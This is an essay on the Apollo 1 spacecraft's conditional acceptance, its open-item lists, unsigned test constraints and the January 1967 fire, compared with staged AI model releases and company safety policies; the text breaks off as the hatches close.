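# Apollo's conditional certificate and the release of AI models with unfinished safety work

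## What a conditional certificate permits, and the stages of an AI release

In August 1966 NASA accepted the Apollo 1 spacecraft from its manufacturer with 113 significant engineering changes unfinished. Engineers ordered 623 more after delivery, according to NASA's *Report of the Apollo 204 Review Board*. In January 1967 a fire in the spacecraft killed three astronauts during a ground test. AI companies now sometimes release models on the understanding that they will finish outstanding safety work later. The question is whether a company can do that safely, and how relevant Apollo's experience is.

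A conditional certificate is a formal approval that lists work still to do. It is normal to approve a complex machine this way, because it is rarely finished all at once and the people who need it next can often begin before the last part arrives. It matters which step the approval authorises, and Apollo had many steps that are easy to confuse.

### Changes, open items and gates

The Apollo 1 spacecraft was number 012. Its crew sat in a cone-shaped command module, and a service module behind them held the propulsion system and most of the supplies. North American Aviation built both in Downey, California, for launch from Kennedy Space Center in Florida. The mission was to be the first crewed Apollo flight. NASA called it AS-204, which is why the board that investigated the fire has 204 in its name.

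Engineers kept changing the design while technicians built and tested the hardware. They made each change through an engineering order, an instruction to alter the design or build of the spacecraft. A "released" order had only been approved for implementation. A separate work sheet then authorised technicians to carry it out, and they logged the parts they removed or installed. The configuration panel of NASA's review board counted a log entry as open until the part was back in the condition required for launch and a quality inspector had verified it. One change called for 25 new debris traps made of a different netting. By the day of the fatal test, technicians had removed all the old traps and installed 11 of the new ones, so the change was approved and under way but still open.

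An open item is any required work, testing or documentation that nobody has both finished and verified. It stays open until both are done, even if someone has signed its record as closed. The historical panel of NASA's review board found that, on spacecraft 012, staff could close the record of a repaired fault with a note that the retest would happen during some later test. A last-minute deviation from the later test's procedure could then delete the retest.

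NASA's means of keeping open items from reaching a flight was the gate, a decision point that a spacecraft may not pass until it meets stated requirements. A program directive set six main checkpoints:

1. The Preliminary Design Review examined the design approach before detailed design, or very early in it.
2. The Critical Design Review examined the nearly complete design before drawings went to manufacture.
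3. The First Article Configuration Inspection compared the spacecraft as built with its drawings.
4. The Certification of Flight Worthiness followed each module from the factory to the launch pad.
5. The Design Certification Review took in the whole mission, including the rocket, the launch complex and the tracking network, and assessed whether the design was safe for a crew.
6. The Flight Readiness Review came last. On NASA's chart of the sequence its question is "Are we ready to fly?"

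Spacecraft 012 departed from this sequence. Its first design review ran from November 1964 to January 1965, after NASA had released the spacecraft for manufacture, so it served as both the preliminary and the critical review. A supplementary critical review followed between February and April 1966. NASA skipped the configuration inspection for the early series of spacecraft because each one differed from the next. These departures came well before anyone had to decide what to do about unfinished changes.

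The decision to accept the spacecraft rested on two further reviews, whose papers show how conditional approval worked in practice. The minutes in North American Aviation's *Customer Acceptance Readiness Review Project Apollo CSM 012 Phase II Report* cover an assessment meeting that ran from 9 a.m. to 10:45 p.m. on 19 July 1966. The steering committee approved the contractor's report on the spacecraft contingent on a list of actions, most with a named owner and a date. Roger Chaffee, one of the astronauts who later died, had reported loose pins and unsealed connectors behind the circuit-breaker panels. NASA's reliability staff had until 29 July to verify that the connectors had passed their qualification tests. The crew also wanted a temperature reading from part of the cooling system. The plug-in unit for it was not due until 2 September and, according to the minutes, would be checked out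 at Kennedy, so everyone at the meeting knew that the spacecraft would ship with this item unfinished.

The formal acceptance board met on 19 August with 66 items before it. According to a reconstruction by NASA's historical panel, the board closed 16, required action on 17 before shipment, and deferred the other 33 because they did not need to hold up shipment. The deferred items included work and tests planned for Kennedy, questions awaiting study results, and data that NASA had requested. Even the actions required before shipment could be waived. Three sensors in the environmental control system had failed, and North American replaced two and obtained a waiver, a permission to leave the requirement unmet, for the third.

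### The certificate's five signatures

The Certificate of Flight Worthiness was a single document to which signatures were added as the spacecraft moved. The Manned Spacecraft Center in Houston was responsible for the spacecraft throughout and had a signatory at every stage.

| Signature | When it falls due | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| First endorsement | Checkout at the factory is complete | The contractor, a Houston quality representative and the program manager's designee |
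| Second endorsement | Receiving inspection at Kennedy is complete | A Kennedy representative, a Houston quality representative and the program manager's designee |
| Third endorsement | Spacecraft and rocket are joined | The same people as for the second endorsement |
| Fourth endorsement | The Flight Readiness Review is complete | A Kennedy representative and the program manager's designee |
| Final certification | NASA declares the spacecraft flight worthy | The Apollo Spacecraft Program Manager |

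The first endorsement for spacecraft 012 is dated 24 August 1966, two days before the command module reached Kennedy. Under the procedure, this endorsement reflected the acceptance board's decisions and the government's receiving form, on which the parties listed missing parts and open work.

This signature allowed North American to ship the spacecraft to Florida with a list of things to finish there. Despite the certificate's name, it did not allow anyone to fly the spacecraft. Flight required the fourth endorsement and the final certification, and NASA had reached neither when the spacecraft burned. NASA had planned the Flight Readiness Review for about two weeks before launch, with a preliminary session a few days earlier to go through waivers, shortages, unresolved faults and open work. North American completed its report for that session on 27 January 1967, the day of the fire.

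NASA approved the design separately. According to the management appendix to NASA's report, a council of the agency's head of manned space flight and the directors of its three space flight centers had to sign a design certification before a mission could proceed with a crew. The council signed the certification for AS-204 on 7 October 1966, but this approval was conditional too. It depended on 109 tests, investigations and actions covering the rocket, the launch complex, the spacecraft and the rest of the mission. So many remained open that the program director called a second review for 21 December. On the day of the fire, 66 of the 89 items from the council's own review were closed.

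On paper, every approval that NASA gave spacecraft 012 left the open work to a later gate, and the last gate came before the flight. NASA kept this arrangement after the fire. NASA's *Apollo Spacecraft Program Management Systems*, from the Apollo 13 inquiry of 1970, describes a meeting two days before launch to close any items that remained from the final readiness review or had arisen since.

The scheme still had a gap, because none of the five endorsements was tied to the moment when a crew was shut inside the spacecraft. On 18 October 1966 the flight crew began a test in the altitude chamber at Kennedy, eleven weeks before workers joined the spacecraft to its rocket and the third endorsement fell due. A more modest procedure governed crewed tests on the ground. Before each test, NASA and contractor engineers met to review the open items and list those that technicians had to deal with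 first. The same procedure covered the test in which the crew died.

### Stages of an AI release

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a company sets by training. Companies usually widen access to a model in stages, and the larger ones have published rules about what must happen at each stage. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI-evaluation nonprofit METR, compares twelve companies' rules as they stood in December 2025.

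The narrowest stage is staff use, where a company's own employees use the model, for instance to write code or do research. The next stage is limited access. Microsoft's policy provides for sharing a model first with defined groups of trusted users, so that the company can learn how it performs in use before general availability. At general availability, the public or any paying customer can use the model, normally on servers that the developer or a partner controls. As safeguards, the company can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, screen inputs and outputs with automated classifiers, and monitor accounts for abuse.

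Some companies go further and publish the weights, creating an open-weight model that people can download and run without the developer. METR points out that deployment safeguards are effective only while the developer keeps the weights secure and in its possession, and a company cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. OpenAI lists the release of weights among the changes that can make its earlier assessments of a model's capabilities and safeguards out of date. A company can stop at any of these stages or skip one.

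For a danger such as a stranger using the model to help make a biological weapon, staff use roughly corresponds to the delivery of a spacecraft and general availability to its flight. The public's exposure is small until people outside the company can use the model. During staff use, the model is like a spacecraft sent to Florida, in the hands of people who will keep working on it.

The answer changes if the worry is what the model can do inside the company. A model able to automate AI research can be put to that work as soon as the developer's own staff have access to it. Google DeepMind's rules reflect this difference. For misuse risks, its reviewers must judge the safety case, a documented argument that the risk is acceptable, to be adequate before any external deployment. For risks from a model's ability to do machine-learning research, they must do so before large-scale internal deployment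 as well. OpenAI requires safeguards even earlier, during development, for models at the highest capability level it defines, "Critical", whether or not it intends to release them. A dangerous model on a poorly secured server is also a hazard before anyone uses it, because it could be stolen.

So staff use can count as delivery for one hazard and as flight for another, depending on which people and systems a fault could harm, and for how long. Limited access is harder to classify. Its closest Apollo equivalent is the crewed ground test. In both, a small, known group uses the product before anyone has declared it ready, partly to find out what is wrong with it. A fault can still harm these people even if the stage is called a trial.

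The comparison is inexact in one respect that favours Apollo, because the astronauts knew the spacecraft and had a voice in its reviews. Chaffee and Edward White, who died with him, both put items on the July list. A model on general release can harm people who have never used it and had no say in any review. NASA's certificate of August 1966 permitted moving a spacecraft from one group of technicians to another. A company that releases a model to the public with important safety work unfinished has therefore gone well beyond what that certificate allowed.

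### Conditions and promises

Much also depends on what happens if the listed work never gets done. A condition before release is a requirement that a company must meet before people are exposed to the product. OpenAI's policy sets one for any model that reaches its "High" capability threshold, the level at which a model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm. Before deploying such a model, the company must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision on whether the safeguards are sufficient and may accept some remaining risk, which allows something very like North American's waiver.

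A condition after release is a requirement that a company may meet later but must meet to keep its permission. Anthropic's policy, in the version current in December 2025, set such a condition for a model that turned out to need stronger safeguards than the company could put in place at once. Anthropic would first look for interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some of the model's responses. If none would do, it would withdraw the model and replace it with a less capable one until the safeguards were ready.

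Without that threat, only a promise remains. xAI said it would deploy a system only if the system answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It also said it planned further thresholds tied to other benchmarks, but it set no date for them and named no consequence for a released model if they never appeared.

Whether the 33 items that NASA deferred in August 1966 were more like conditions before or after an AI release depends on which Apollo event is compared to the release. If it is delivery, the items resembled conditions after release, because the work was left for later. If it is the flight, they were conditions before release, which is how they were treated in the review sequence. For the ground tests in between, an item counted as a condition only if the engineers at the pre-test meeting put it on their list.

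The law can also make a company's promise binding. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a company that writes a deadline into its framework has a legal duty to meet it. A plan to add thresholds at some unstated time legally commits the company to very little.

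## Spacecraft 012 at delivery: 113 unfinished changes and an incomplete list

NASA decided whether to take delivery of spacecraft 012 at two meetings at North American Aviation's plant in Downey, on 19 July and 19 August 1966. The reviewers went through the spacecraft system by system and sent plenty of work back to the factory, but the list of unfinished work that went with it to Florida was incomplete. NASA's investigators could not say afterwards how many items had been open.

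### Two meetings at Downey

Reviewers assigned 193 actions at the July meeting, according to the historical panel of NASA's review board. Of these, 127 affected the program or the mission, and 66 were requests for data or documents. The minutes in North American Aviation's *Customer Acceptance Readiness Review* show the reviewers arguing over which work could wait. North American's test staff wanted to wait until Kennedy to fill the fuel cells' coolant system, because on the previous spacecraft a leak after filling could have meant purging and refilling the whole system. NASA had already told them to fill it at Downey, and that instruction stood. North American had also planned to fit a structural part at Kennedy, but the reviewers moved that work to Downey. NASA ordered seven more tests of the environmental control system, which supplied the crew with oxygen and removed heat, and North American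 needed formal permission to skip any of them.

Other work had to wait for test equipment or parts. A supplier was still building the equipment to check a pump on the oxygen tanks and would not finish it before the spacecraft shipped. One control panel was due on 19 August, too late for the shipping date.

Of the 66 items that went to the acceptance board in August, 33 came from the July meeting. The board also had the results of later tests of the whole spacecraft and of a check in which the crew climbed in to try out their equipment. Its job was to decide whether the spacecraft was ready to ship, but one part, the service module, had reached Kennedy on 10 August, nine days before the board met.

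The board wanted 17 items dealt with before the rest of the spacecraft left, and North American settled most of them outright. It replaced a faulty inverter, which supplied alternating current, and an oxygen regulator that did not work, and it tested the replacements. A device for removing water from the suit circuit passed its test only after technicians had installed two new units. The company settled other items only in part:

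| Item before the board | What North American did before shipment | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Checks of the oxygen circuit to the crew's suits | Finished the test procedure | Eight problems to resolve at Kennedy |
| Fit and function of the crew's equipment | Finished the check | Twelve problems to resolve at Kennedy |
| A warning light that came on with no visible cause | Replaced a defective switch | A test of the new switch at Kennedy |
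| A carbon dioxide gauge that jumped to full scale | Tested it again and found it satisfactory, although the automatic checkout equipment gave different readings | A calibration check at Kennedy |
| Flammable materials in the cabin | Surveyed the cabin and listed the undesirable materials | The materials themselves |

The last and most troubling of these concerned Velcro and other materials in the cabin, which the board's papers described as "unsatisfactory for flight". North American surveyed the cabin, with NASA taking part, and reported the results in an internal letter of 22 August. That was enough for shipment, and the recorded resolution does not mention removing anything. The matter was unsettled again by January 1967, when the spacecraft program manager's draft report for the flight readiness review put the number of non-metallic materials in the command module at about 1,300. Around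 300 failed the contractor's criteria, 350 met them, and the remaining 650 had no status. NASA's review board later named the extensive combustible material in the cabin among the conditions that led to the fire.

### Whether the certificate was conditional

Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*, a history of the Apollo launch facilities, says that NASA issued a Certificate of Flight Worthiness that listed incomplete work. Popular accounts say that North American shipped the spacecraft under a "conditional" certificate, but neither *Moonport* nor the historical panel of NASA's review board uses that word to describe it.

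Under NASA's procedure, the certificate was meant to certify that each module was "a complete and qualified item prior to shipment" and to inform the program director of any deficiencies. A module with 100 or more changes outstanding was not complete in any ordinary sense, so in practice the reported deficiencies qualified the claim that it was complete. "Conditional" is therefore a fair description of what NASA did in August, but the word seems to come from a later writer. The people involved did use similar language at other stages. In July the steering committee made its approval of the contractor's report "contingent" on the listed actions, and the design certification in October was also contingent.

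It is also unclear where the conditions were written down. *Moonport* puts them in the certificate itself. According to the historical panel, the open work was listed on the government's receiving form, which the certificate was supposed to reflect, so any work missing from the form would also have been missing from the conditions.

### Three counts of the unfinished changes

The best-known figure comes from the main report of NASA's review board, which gives 113 "significant" engineering orders, or changes, as not completed when the command module was delivered. In an appendix to the same report, the board's configuration panel counted 164 changes not completed when Kennedy received the spacecraft. Neither passage refers to the other or explains the difference of 51.

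The difference between the two counts remains unexplained. The board may have left out 51 changes that it considered minor, which would explain the word "significant". Or it may have counted only changes to the command module, which is what its sentence mentions, while the panel counted changes to the whole spacecraft. Another appendix weakens both explanations. In its narrative of the work at Kennedy, NASA's historical panel says that "the spacecraft" arrived with 113 approved design changes not yet incorporated, without calling them significant or limiting them to the command module.

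The figure of 164 is better supported than 113 as the total number of unfinished changes. Apollo Explorer's *The Apollo Spacecraft*, a chronology of the program, records that Kennedy's Apollo program manager, John Shinkle, gave the same figure in October 1966, more than three months before the fire. It also fits the later records. Adding the 623 changes that engineers released after delivery to 164, then subtracting the 80 that the configuration panel found open at the fatal test, gives 707, the number of completed changes on the historical panel's chart. Starting from 113 gives 656. Shinkle and the investigators may have used the same Kennedy records, so this is not fully independent confirmation. It still suggests that 164 is the right figure to add to 623, and that using 113 would mix a count of significant changes with a count of all changes.

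Shinkle also reported that the data package accompanying the spacecraft appeared to identify only 126 changes. This figure is more damaging than the other two because, by Kennedy's count, it means nearly a quarter of the unfinished changes were missing from the contractor's papers when the spacecraft shipped.

These figures don't measure danger. Houston's change control board approved changes in larger units called master change records, each of which might require several engineering orders, and 32 records accounted for all 164. An order might cover anything from a drawing to the cabin wiring. The figures also leave out other open items, such as missing parts, faults and tests that nobody had run.

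### The list that kept growing

North American and the government needed three attempts to produce an accurate receiving form for the command module. According to NASA's historical panel, the first version, dated 19 August, did not list all the missing parts or any of the equipment that workers had removed for shipment. The second is dated 25 August. After the command module arrived in Florida, people found more missing parts, more removed equipment and more loose items that had travelled with it. A third version followed on 27 September, and the parties also rearranged the form because the earlier versions had been hard to read.

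The first endorsement of the certificate is dated 24 August, when the first version of the form was still in force. A new version replaced it the next day. Some of the signatories may have known that a correction was coming, but they certified the spacecraft against a list that was already wrong. The version that finally corrected the list appeared a month after the command module had reached Kennedy.

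The historical panel found that the contractor had submitted an incomplete list of open items at shipment, and that a revision had "significantly and substantially enlarged" it. The panel concluded that the contractor had not identified the true status of the spacecraft. NASA's review board went further and stated that the number of open items at shipment "was not known". The board listed this first among its examples of problems in operating practice, and blamed the examples as a group on program management and on relations between NASA's centers and with the contractor.

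According to Apollo Explorer's chronology, the number of changes had risen from 164 to 377 by 24 September, an increase of 213 in a month. Kennedy thought North American should have been able to identify about 150 of those 213 by the acceptance review. If that is right, some 314 changes were either open or foreseeable in August, and the data package listed two in five of them.

Kennedy's staff were hardly neutral, since they had to do the work that the factory had not done. C. H. Bolender, the NASA headquarters official who passed the figures to the program director, qualified them with "if this were true". He proposed only that North American give NASA a clearer view, at the acceptance review, of the changes it was going to send to Florida. But the three versions of the receiving form support Kennedy's estimate, and they do not depend on anyone's opinion of what the factory should have foreseen.

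An incomplete list did particular harm in this system because the acceptance report recorded only open items, so anything the contractor forgot to list looked the same as something it had finished. After the fire, the historical panel inferred that North American Aviation had dealt with the actions from the design reviews of early 1966, because none of them appeared among the open items. As confirmation, the panel had a letter dated 23 March 1967, a copy of which is bound into the company's report. In it, NASA's project engineer wrote that reviewers had settled the last three items on 18 July 1966 and that the company had never submitted a final summary. The panel's inference was probably correct in this case, but relying on such a list was a risky way to run an acceptance review.

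### The design certification of October 1966

On 7 October 1966, six weeks after the command module arrived in Florida, NASA's senior managers gave the mission another conditional approval. They certified the design as "flightworthy, pending satisfactory resolution of listed open items", according to Apollo Explorer's launch-site history. The managers responsible for each part of the spacecraft had already signed memoranda with North American's design engineers certifying it "with contingencies". Of the mission's 109 conditions, 46 concerned the spacecraft. The reviewing board had set 38 of these, and the spacecraft program manager had added eight.

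This document was better than the August certificate because its conditions were attached to it and NASA made arrangements for problems that nobody had yet found. Apollo Explorer's chronology records that George Mueller, the head of manned space flight, asked every manager on the same day to re-examine their systems and file a new statement once most of the actions were complete. In November the program director, Samuel Phillips, required the new statements to affirm that the earlier reservations and any design problems found since the review had been resolved, and that the original certification was still valid. Managers had to list specifically anything they wanted to leave until the flight readiness review.

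At least one condition worked as intended. The list included a fault in the water boiler, which cooled the spacecraft by evaporation and had become blocked by contamination. On 12 October, five days after the certification, Phillips wrote to the parent company of the environmental control unit's manufacturer that the unit was "again in serious trouble" and that it threatened a major delay to the first flight. He blamed inadequate development testing and poor workmanship. NASA could have tried to waive the requirement, but it let the launch date slip while the manufacturer finished testing a corrected boiler.

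The October certificate was weak because managers were certifying a design that engineers were still altering. The number of changes had more than doubled in the month before the board completed its review. On 19 October NASA announced that this would be the first crewed Apollo mission, and it attributed the decision to the board's review. It had not set a launch date, but it had told the public who would fly and in which spacecraft while many of the certificate's conditions were still open.

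### The case for accepting an unfinished spacecraft

NASA had good reasons to take delivery in August. Delivery alone put no astronaut at risk. This was the first Apollo spacecraft meant to carry a crew, and some of the later changes arose for that reason or because the astronauts asked for them. Late changes could make the spacecraft safer. In early October, for example, technicians at Kennedy installed a modification that gave the crew more leverage to open the hatch. If NASA had refused to accept a spacecraft with any change outstanding, it would have had to postpone delivery repeatedly or discourage people from proposing improvements.

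NASA's review board accepted part of this argument. It noted that spacecraft 012 had needed more effort and rework at Kennedy than the first crewed Gemini, the two-person spacecraft that preceded Apollo, but did not regard this as proof of excessive trouble, since Apollo was considerably more complex. It added that many prelaunch tests bring equipment, procedures and people together for the first time, so some faults are bound to appear. But it thought the amount of rework suggested that North American had shipped the spacecraft before adequately completing its design, qualification and manufacture.

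The evidence from Kennedy supports that suspicion. According to NASA's historical panel, many of the changes there were made because parts did not fit or did not work. Joining the command and service modules normally took 16 hours but this time took 64, for reasons unrelated to the crew's wishes. The attaching hardware was newly designed, and the factory's plan had not required workers to fit the final heat shield before joining the modules there. Staff at Kennedy also needed calibration curves to tell when the joint was tight enough. The factory had forgotten to send the curves, which were then lost, and the staff had to produce new ones.

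It is harder to judge whether shipping early helped the schedule. It was supposed to let Kennedy start its own work while the remaining changes went in. But after inspecting the command module, Kennedy stopped testing for fifteen days to install changes and make repairs, because work on that scale could have invalidated the next major test. The cabin was built for three people, which limited how much work could be done at once. Apollo Explorer's launch-site history describes as many workers as could fit swarming into it. By 14 September the spacecraft was four days behind a schedule that NASA had issued only a week earlier. The same changes would have taken time at Downey too, perhaps as much, so shipping early did not necessarily delay the spacecraft, but it probably saved less time than its supporters had hoped.

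On balance, NASA could reasonably have accepted a spacecraft with 164 unfinished changes if it had known what they were. Before approving unfinished work, someone has to look at each missing piece and decide that it can wait. Nobody can do that for an item that is not on the list, and such an item has no owner or deadline either. A conditional approval therefore depends on the quality of its list, and the August list was poor. Even a complete list would not have been enough, though. The board's list explicitly included the flammable materials, and the board got a second list before shipment. The list also needed to include the conditions the cabin had to meet before anyone could close that item.

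## Spacecraft 012 after delivery: 623 further changes and the fatal test

Engineers released 623 more changes to spacecraft 012, about four a day, between the command module's arrival at Kennedy in late August 1966 and the fire on 27 January 1967. Technicians completed most of the outstanding work, but the records fell behind the work, and on the day of the fatal test nobody had an up-to-date, signed list of what had to be finished before the test.

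### Five months at Kennedy

The first test of all the spacecraft's systems together began in mid-September and went badly. According to Apollo Explorer's launch-site history, the number of fault reports rose from 80 to 152 in six days. Some faults dated from the factory, where workers had not pushed several pins fully into a connector behind the warning panel. Technicians at Kennedy removed seven cabin panels and X-rayed them to check for more faults. A seal in the fuel cells' coolant system had no hole in it and blocked the flow. The crew's couches had about twelve major defects, and design engineers had to travel from the factory to help correct them. In October an inverter failed during the first crewed altitude test, and a faulty oxygen regulator turned out to have a design flaw.

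Rework could also introduce new faults. According to a report from that October, reproduced by NASA's historical panel, technicians kept finding bent pins in electrical connectors. Many connectors were almost inaccessible, so people often had to join them without seeing them. The contractor's repair manual let technicians straighten smaller pins bent by up to 90 degrees, which the report called "a very unreliable fix".

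The environmental control unit caused some of the longest delays. On 27 October NASA decided to send it back to the factory for the change to its water boiler. Technicians had to take out the couches to reach it. A new version arrived on 8 November, but three weeks later they saw a few drops of coolant on the cabin floor beneath it. They searched for three days without finding the leak, then sent the unit back to the factory, which could not find one either. When the unit returned in mid-December and technicians refilled the cooling system, the drops reappeared. The team assumed that the seals leaked only during filling, and decided to continue testing and watch for further leaks. Apollo Explorer's history describes the December unit as a third one, but the historical panel's more detailed account describes it as the second unit, returned from the factory.

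Coolant leaks were a fire hazard because the mixture of water and glycol leaves a residue that conducts electricity and can burn. NASA's review board found records of six leaks or spills, totalling 90 ounces. In one case the coolant wetted wiring, which technicians then cleaned. The board found no evidence that residue started the fire, but could not rule out that some had gone unnoticed.

Apollo Explorer says the test teams worked around the clock from the spacecraft's arrival, with only Christmas and New Year's Day off. This is slightly exaggerated, since no work was scheduled on one Sunday in January, according to NASA's own narrative. Despite the pace, NASA had to revise the schedule twice, in November and December.

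The work then went much better. On 29 and 30 December the backup crew completed an altitude test with all systems working normally, according to the historical panel, and said at the debriefing that they were completely satisfied with the spacecraft. Apollo Explorer's history mentions six major problems at this point, including one with the radio, but they delayed the work only briefly. By 20 January the team was five days ahead of schedule.

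### What the figure of 623 means

Engineers released 623 changes after Spacecraft 012 was delivered, but technicians had not completed all of them before the fire. NASA's configuration panel found that at least 22 recent releases had neither been carried out nor reached Kennedy's records. The panel counted 80 open changes in all.

| | Altitude test, 29 December | Fatal test, 27 January |
|---|---|---|
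| Open changes | 60 | 80 |
| Open entries in the work logs | 308 | 384 |

Counting the 164 already open on receipt, technicians had 787 changes to make and had closed all but 80, or about nine in ten.

This sum assumes that the 80 open changes include the 22 missing from the records, and that every change no longer open had been completed. The first assumption is probably right, because it gives 707 completed changes, the same total as in the historical panel's chart. The totals would differ if another 22 had been open. The second may be wrong, because engineers might have cancelled or replaced some changes, and the totals alone don't show whether they did. The same chart shows only 770 changes released and 63 open, each 17 fewer than the configuration panel's figure, most likely because it left out most of the unrecorded changes.

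The safest conclusion is that the backlog had stopped shrinking in the four weeks before the fire. The figures rise from 60 in December to 80 in January, but the December figure came from the configuration records, while the January figure includes the 22 changes that were missing from them. Without those, the January figure is 58, close to December's. The records may have been behind in December too, so the true figure then may have been higher than 60. The log entries are even harder to compare, because 125 of the 384 in January were for parts that technicians had removed or installed specifically for the test.

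The configuration panel also asked how the open changes related to the test. Engineers had scheduled 20 of the 80 for later, and 4 did not affect the spacecraft's configuration. For the other 56, there was "no defined relationship" between the test requirements and whether the work was open. No design document specified which changes the spacecraft needed before technicians shut three people inside it, so the test organisation had to work that out. In the panel's opinion, this prevented a complete assessment of which unfinished work should have delayed the test.

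The nontrivial open work included fitting protective covers over wiring and connectors in the crew compartment. Technicians had left this job partly done because they were short of parts, and the test team considered the result acceptable for the test.

### The unsigned constraints list

Before each test, engineers reviewed the open items and drew up a constraints list of the work they had to finish first. NASA's test conductor had to sign the list before the test could begin.

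NASA's historical panel defined a constraint as an open item that would "interfere with, or prohibit, the successful completion" of the test. Under this definition, an item that made the cabin more dangerous without affecting the test would not obviously count as a constraint.

The 23 January review for the fatal test produced 28 constraints. Daily status reports recorded further work that accumulated over the next four days, but nobody formally updated the list of constraints. On 26 January, three NASA officials and two from North American met to go over what was left and agreed that several items on the list could wait until the later flight readiness test.

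On the morning of the test, the test conductor and his North American counterpart decided not to sign the list because it was out of date. They asked for a discrepancy record stating that there was no signed list, and went ahead after each systems engineer gave a verbal "go". One engineer gave a qualified "go", having not finished reviewing the data from an earlier test. The status of the unsigned and newly added items was to be filled in after the test.

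Refusing to sign was more honest than certifying a list they knew was incomplete. But the signature was supposed to be required before the test could start, and by recording its absence and carrying on, they turned it into paperwork to finish afterwards.

Charles Gay, NASA's chief spacecraft test conductor, defended the decision in a memorandum to the investigators. He wrote that the team had kept the open items under constant review, that its engineers knew the spacecraft's status, and that no open work prevented the test. The daily meetings support the first claim. The second is harder to accept, because NASA's configuration panel, which included Gay, found that Kennedy's records were missing 22 changes. Engineers who relied on those records could have been unaware of changes that affected the spacecraft's status.

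According to an account of the preparations in NASA's report, the list was not updated because there was limited time between tests. This is a weak excuse, since the team had been five days ahead of schedule a week earlier and had signed off the constraints for the previous test before starting it on 25 January.

The procedure also did not require quality control staff to approve the list, or require the team to list earlier tests that nobody had formally accepted. When the fatal test began, the summary sheets for the altitude test and for a January test of the spacecraft's systems at the launch pad were unsigned.

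### Retests and late revisions

Closed records were not entirely reliable either. The historical panel's charts show 2,331 fault records at Kennedy, of which staff had closed 2,282, or 98 per cent. But staff could close a record before a retest, and the retest might never take place, so a closed record did not prove that a repair had worked. Checking was inefficient because staff filed records by document type, and anyone who wanted the history of one system had to search through all of them.

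The number of retests lost this way is unclear. NASA's test procedures panel examined the changes made between the December altitude test and the fatal test, and found that the team had carried out all the required retests except for a listed set. This suggests that the loophole did limited damage in the last month, but the finding doesn't cover the four months before that.

The team had deliberately left some of the exceptions open for the fatal test. Radio speech had been unintelligible when the crew wore pressure suits, and engineers wanted to try modified cables with a suited crew. During an altitude test, a crew had complained of smarting eyes. A laboratory found a trace of lithium hydroxide, the chemical used to remove carbon dioxide, in a suit hose, and the team left the record open for further evaluation in the fatal test.

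Leaving these items open was reasonable, because it is hard to check whether a suited astronaut can be understood without a suited astronaut taking part. But it meant the crew would be inside the spacecraft before the team knew whether the repairs had worked, so the test had to be safe even if the repairs had failed.

The test procedure also changed at the last minute. The team received replacements for 209 of its 275 pages at 5:30 p.m. on 26 January, about fourteen hours before technicians switched on the spacecraft's power. The team met at 7 p.m. to discuss the revision and decided to go ahead. Four more pages arrived at 10 a.m. the next day, after the test had begun, and staff made 106 deviations from the procedure during the test.

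The revision replaced a large number of pages but changed less than a quarter of the lines. Many pages were replaced only because the other side of the sheet had changed. About 1 per cent of the changes corrected technical errors. The review board concluded that the revision did not contribute to the accident but arrived too late for staff to become properly familiar with the procedure.

### The order to coat the foam

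The 22 late changes may have included an order to reduce the risk of fire. On 20 January engineers in Downey released an order to inspect polyurethane foam in specified parts of the spacecraft and coat it with silicone rubber to meet the flammability requirements. North American's Florida office issued the order on 27 January, the day of the test. According to NASA's configuration panel, the order was missing from the same records when the test started, and technicians had not carried it out.

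Of all the open changes, this one has the clearest connection with the fire. The panel considered it possibly significant because the foam could fuel a fire and help it spread. NASA had known since the acceptance review in August that the cabin contained unsuitable materials. Engineers had now ordered a remedy for one of them, and the order took a week to reach Florida from California.

It might not have delayed the test even if it had arrived sooner. Uncoated foam would not have interfered with a simulated launch, so the foam was not clearly a constraint under the definition in use. Someone would have had to decide to postpone the test because of the fire risk, and nobody involved thought that risk was high.

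Coating the foam would also have left plenty of other fuel in the cabin. Technicians had added more Velcro after the December altitude test. They had also placed two polyurethane pads over the couch struts to protect equipment during an escape exercise planned for the end of the fatal test. Each pad measured about 20 by 24 inches and was 2 inches thick, and neither appeared in the quality inspection records. The cabin also contained polyethylene bags, paper checklists and nylon sleeves on the oxygen hoses. According to Apollo Explorer's chronology, no flammability rules covered items that were in the cabin for a test but would not fly. No one can know whether coating the foam would have saved the crew, and the configuration panel did not suggest that it would have.

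### Why NASA did not consider the test hazardous

The test on 27 January was called "plugs out" because technicians would unplug the spacecraft's ground connections at simulated launch. It was meant to show that the spacecraft, the rocket and the ground crew could work together in conditions close to those of a flight.

NASA routinely classified a test as hazardous if it involved a fuelled vehicle, propellants that ignite on contact, very cold liquids, high-pressure tanks, live explosive devices or an altitude chamber. The plugs-out test met none of these criteria, so Kennedy's safety office did not review the procedure, and no fire, rescue or medical teams stood by at the pad.

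The test plan had become more dangerous since North American first outlined it in July. In September the astronauts asked to practise an emergency escape at the end of the test, because the later countdown demonstration would involve a fuelled rocket and NASA had classed that demonstration as hazardous. On 31 October NASA decided to run the test with the crew on board, the hatch closed and the cabin full of pure oxygen. NASA's test procedures panel called this a significant change in test philosophy, but nobody reconsidered the test's hazard classification as a result.

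Breathing pure oxygen before launch cleared nitrogen from the astronauts' bodies so that they would not get the bends when the cabin pressure fell. The cabin oxygen would be at about 5 pounds per square inch in space, but on the pad it was at 16.7, slightly above the pressure of the air outside. Tests described in Apollo Explorer's chronology found that Velcro and polyurethane foam burned about twice as fast at roughly the pad pressure as at the pressure planned for space. NASA had set its limit on burning speed using the lower pressure.

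NASA's confidence came from experience. The designers accepted combustible materials in the cabin because they had tried to make every possible source of ignition safe. Pure oxygen had caused no disaster in six years of crewed flights. Once, a light bulb had shattered in an oxygen atmosphere and exposed its hot filament without starting a fire. During the altitude tests, technicians had filled spacecraft 012 with oxygen at above sea-level pressure four times, for a total of six and a quarter hours, about two and a half times as long as in the fatal test. Frank Borman, an astronaut who served on NASA's review board, said that he would not have been worried about entering the spacecraft that day.

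All this showed that a fire was unlikely on any given occasion, but it gave little evidence about whether a crew could survive one. The team had not prepared for a fire inside the cabin, and the hatch made escape very slow.

### The fire

Virgil Grissom, the commander, entered the spacecraft at 1 p.m., followed by Chaffee and White. Grissom noticed an odour in the suits' oxygen supply, and the team stopped the countdown to take a sample. Later analysis found that the odour was unrelated to the fire. Technicians began installing the hatches at 2:42 p.m. and then filled the cabin with oxygen.

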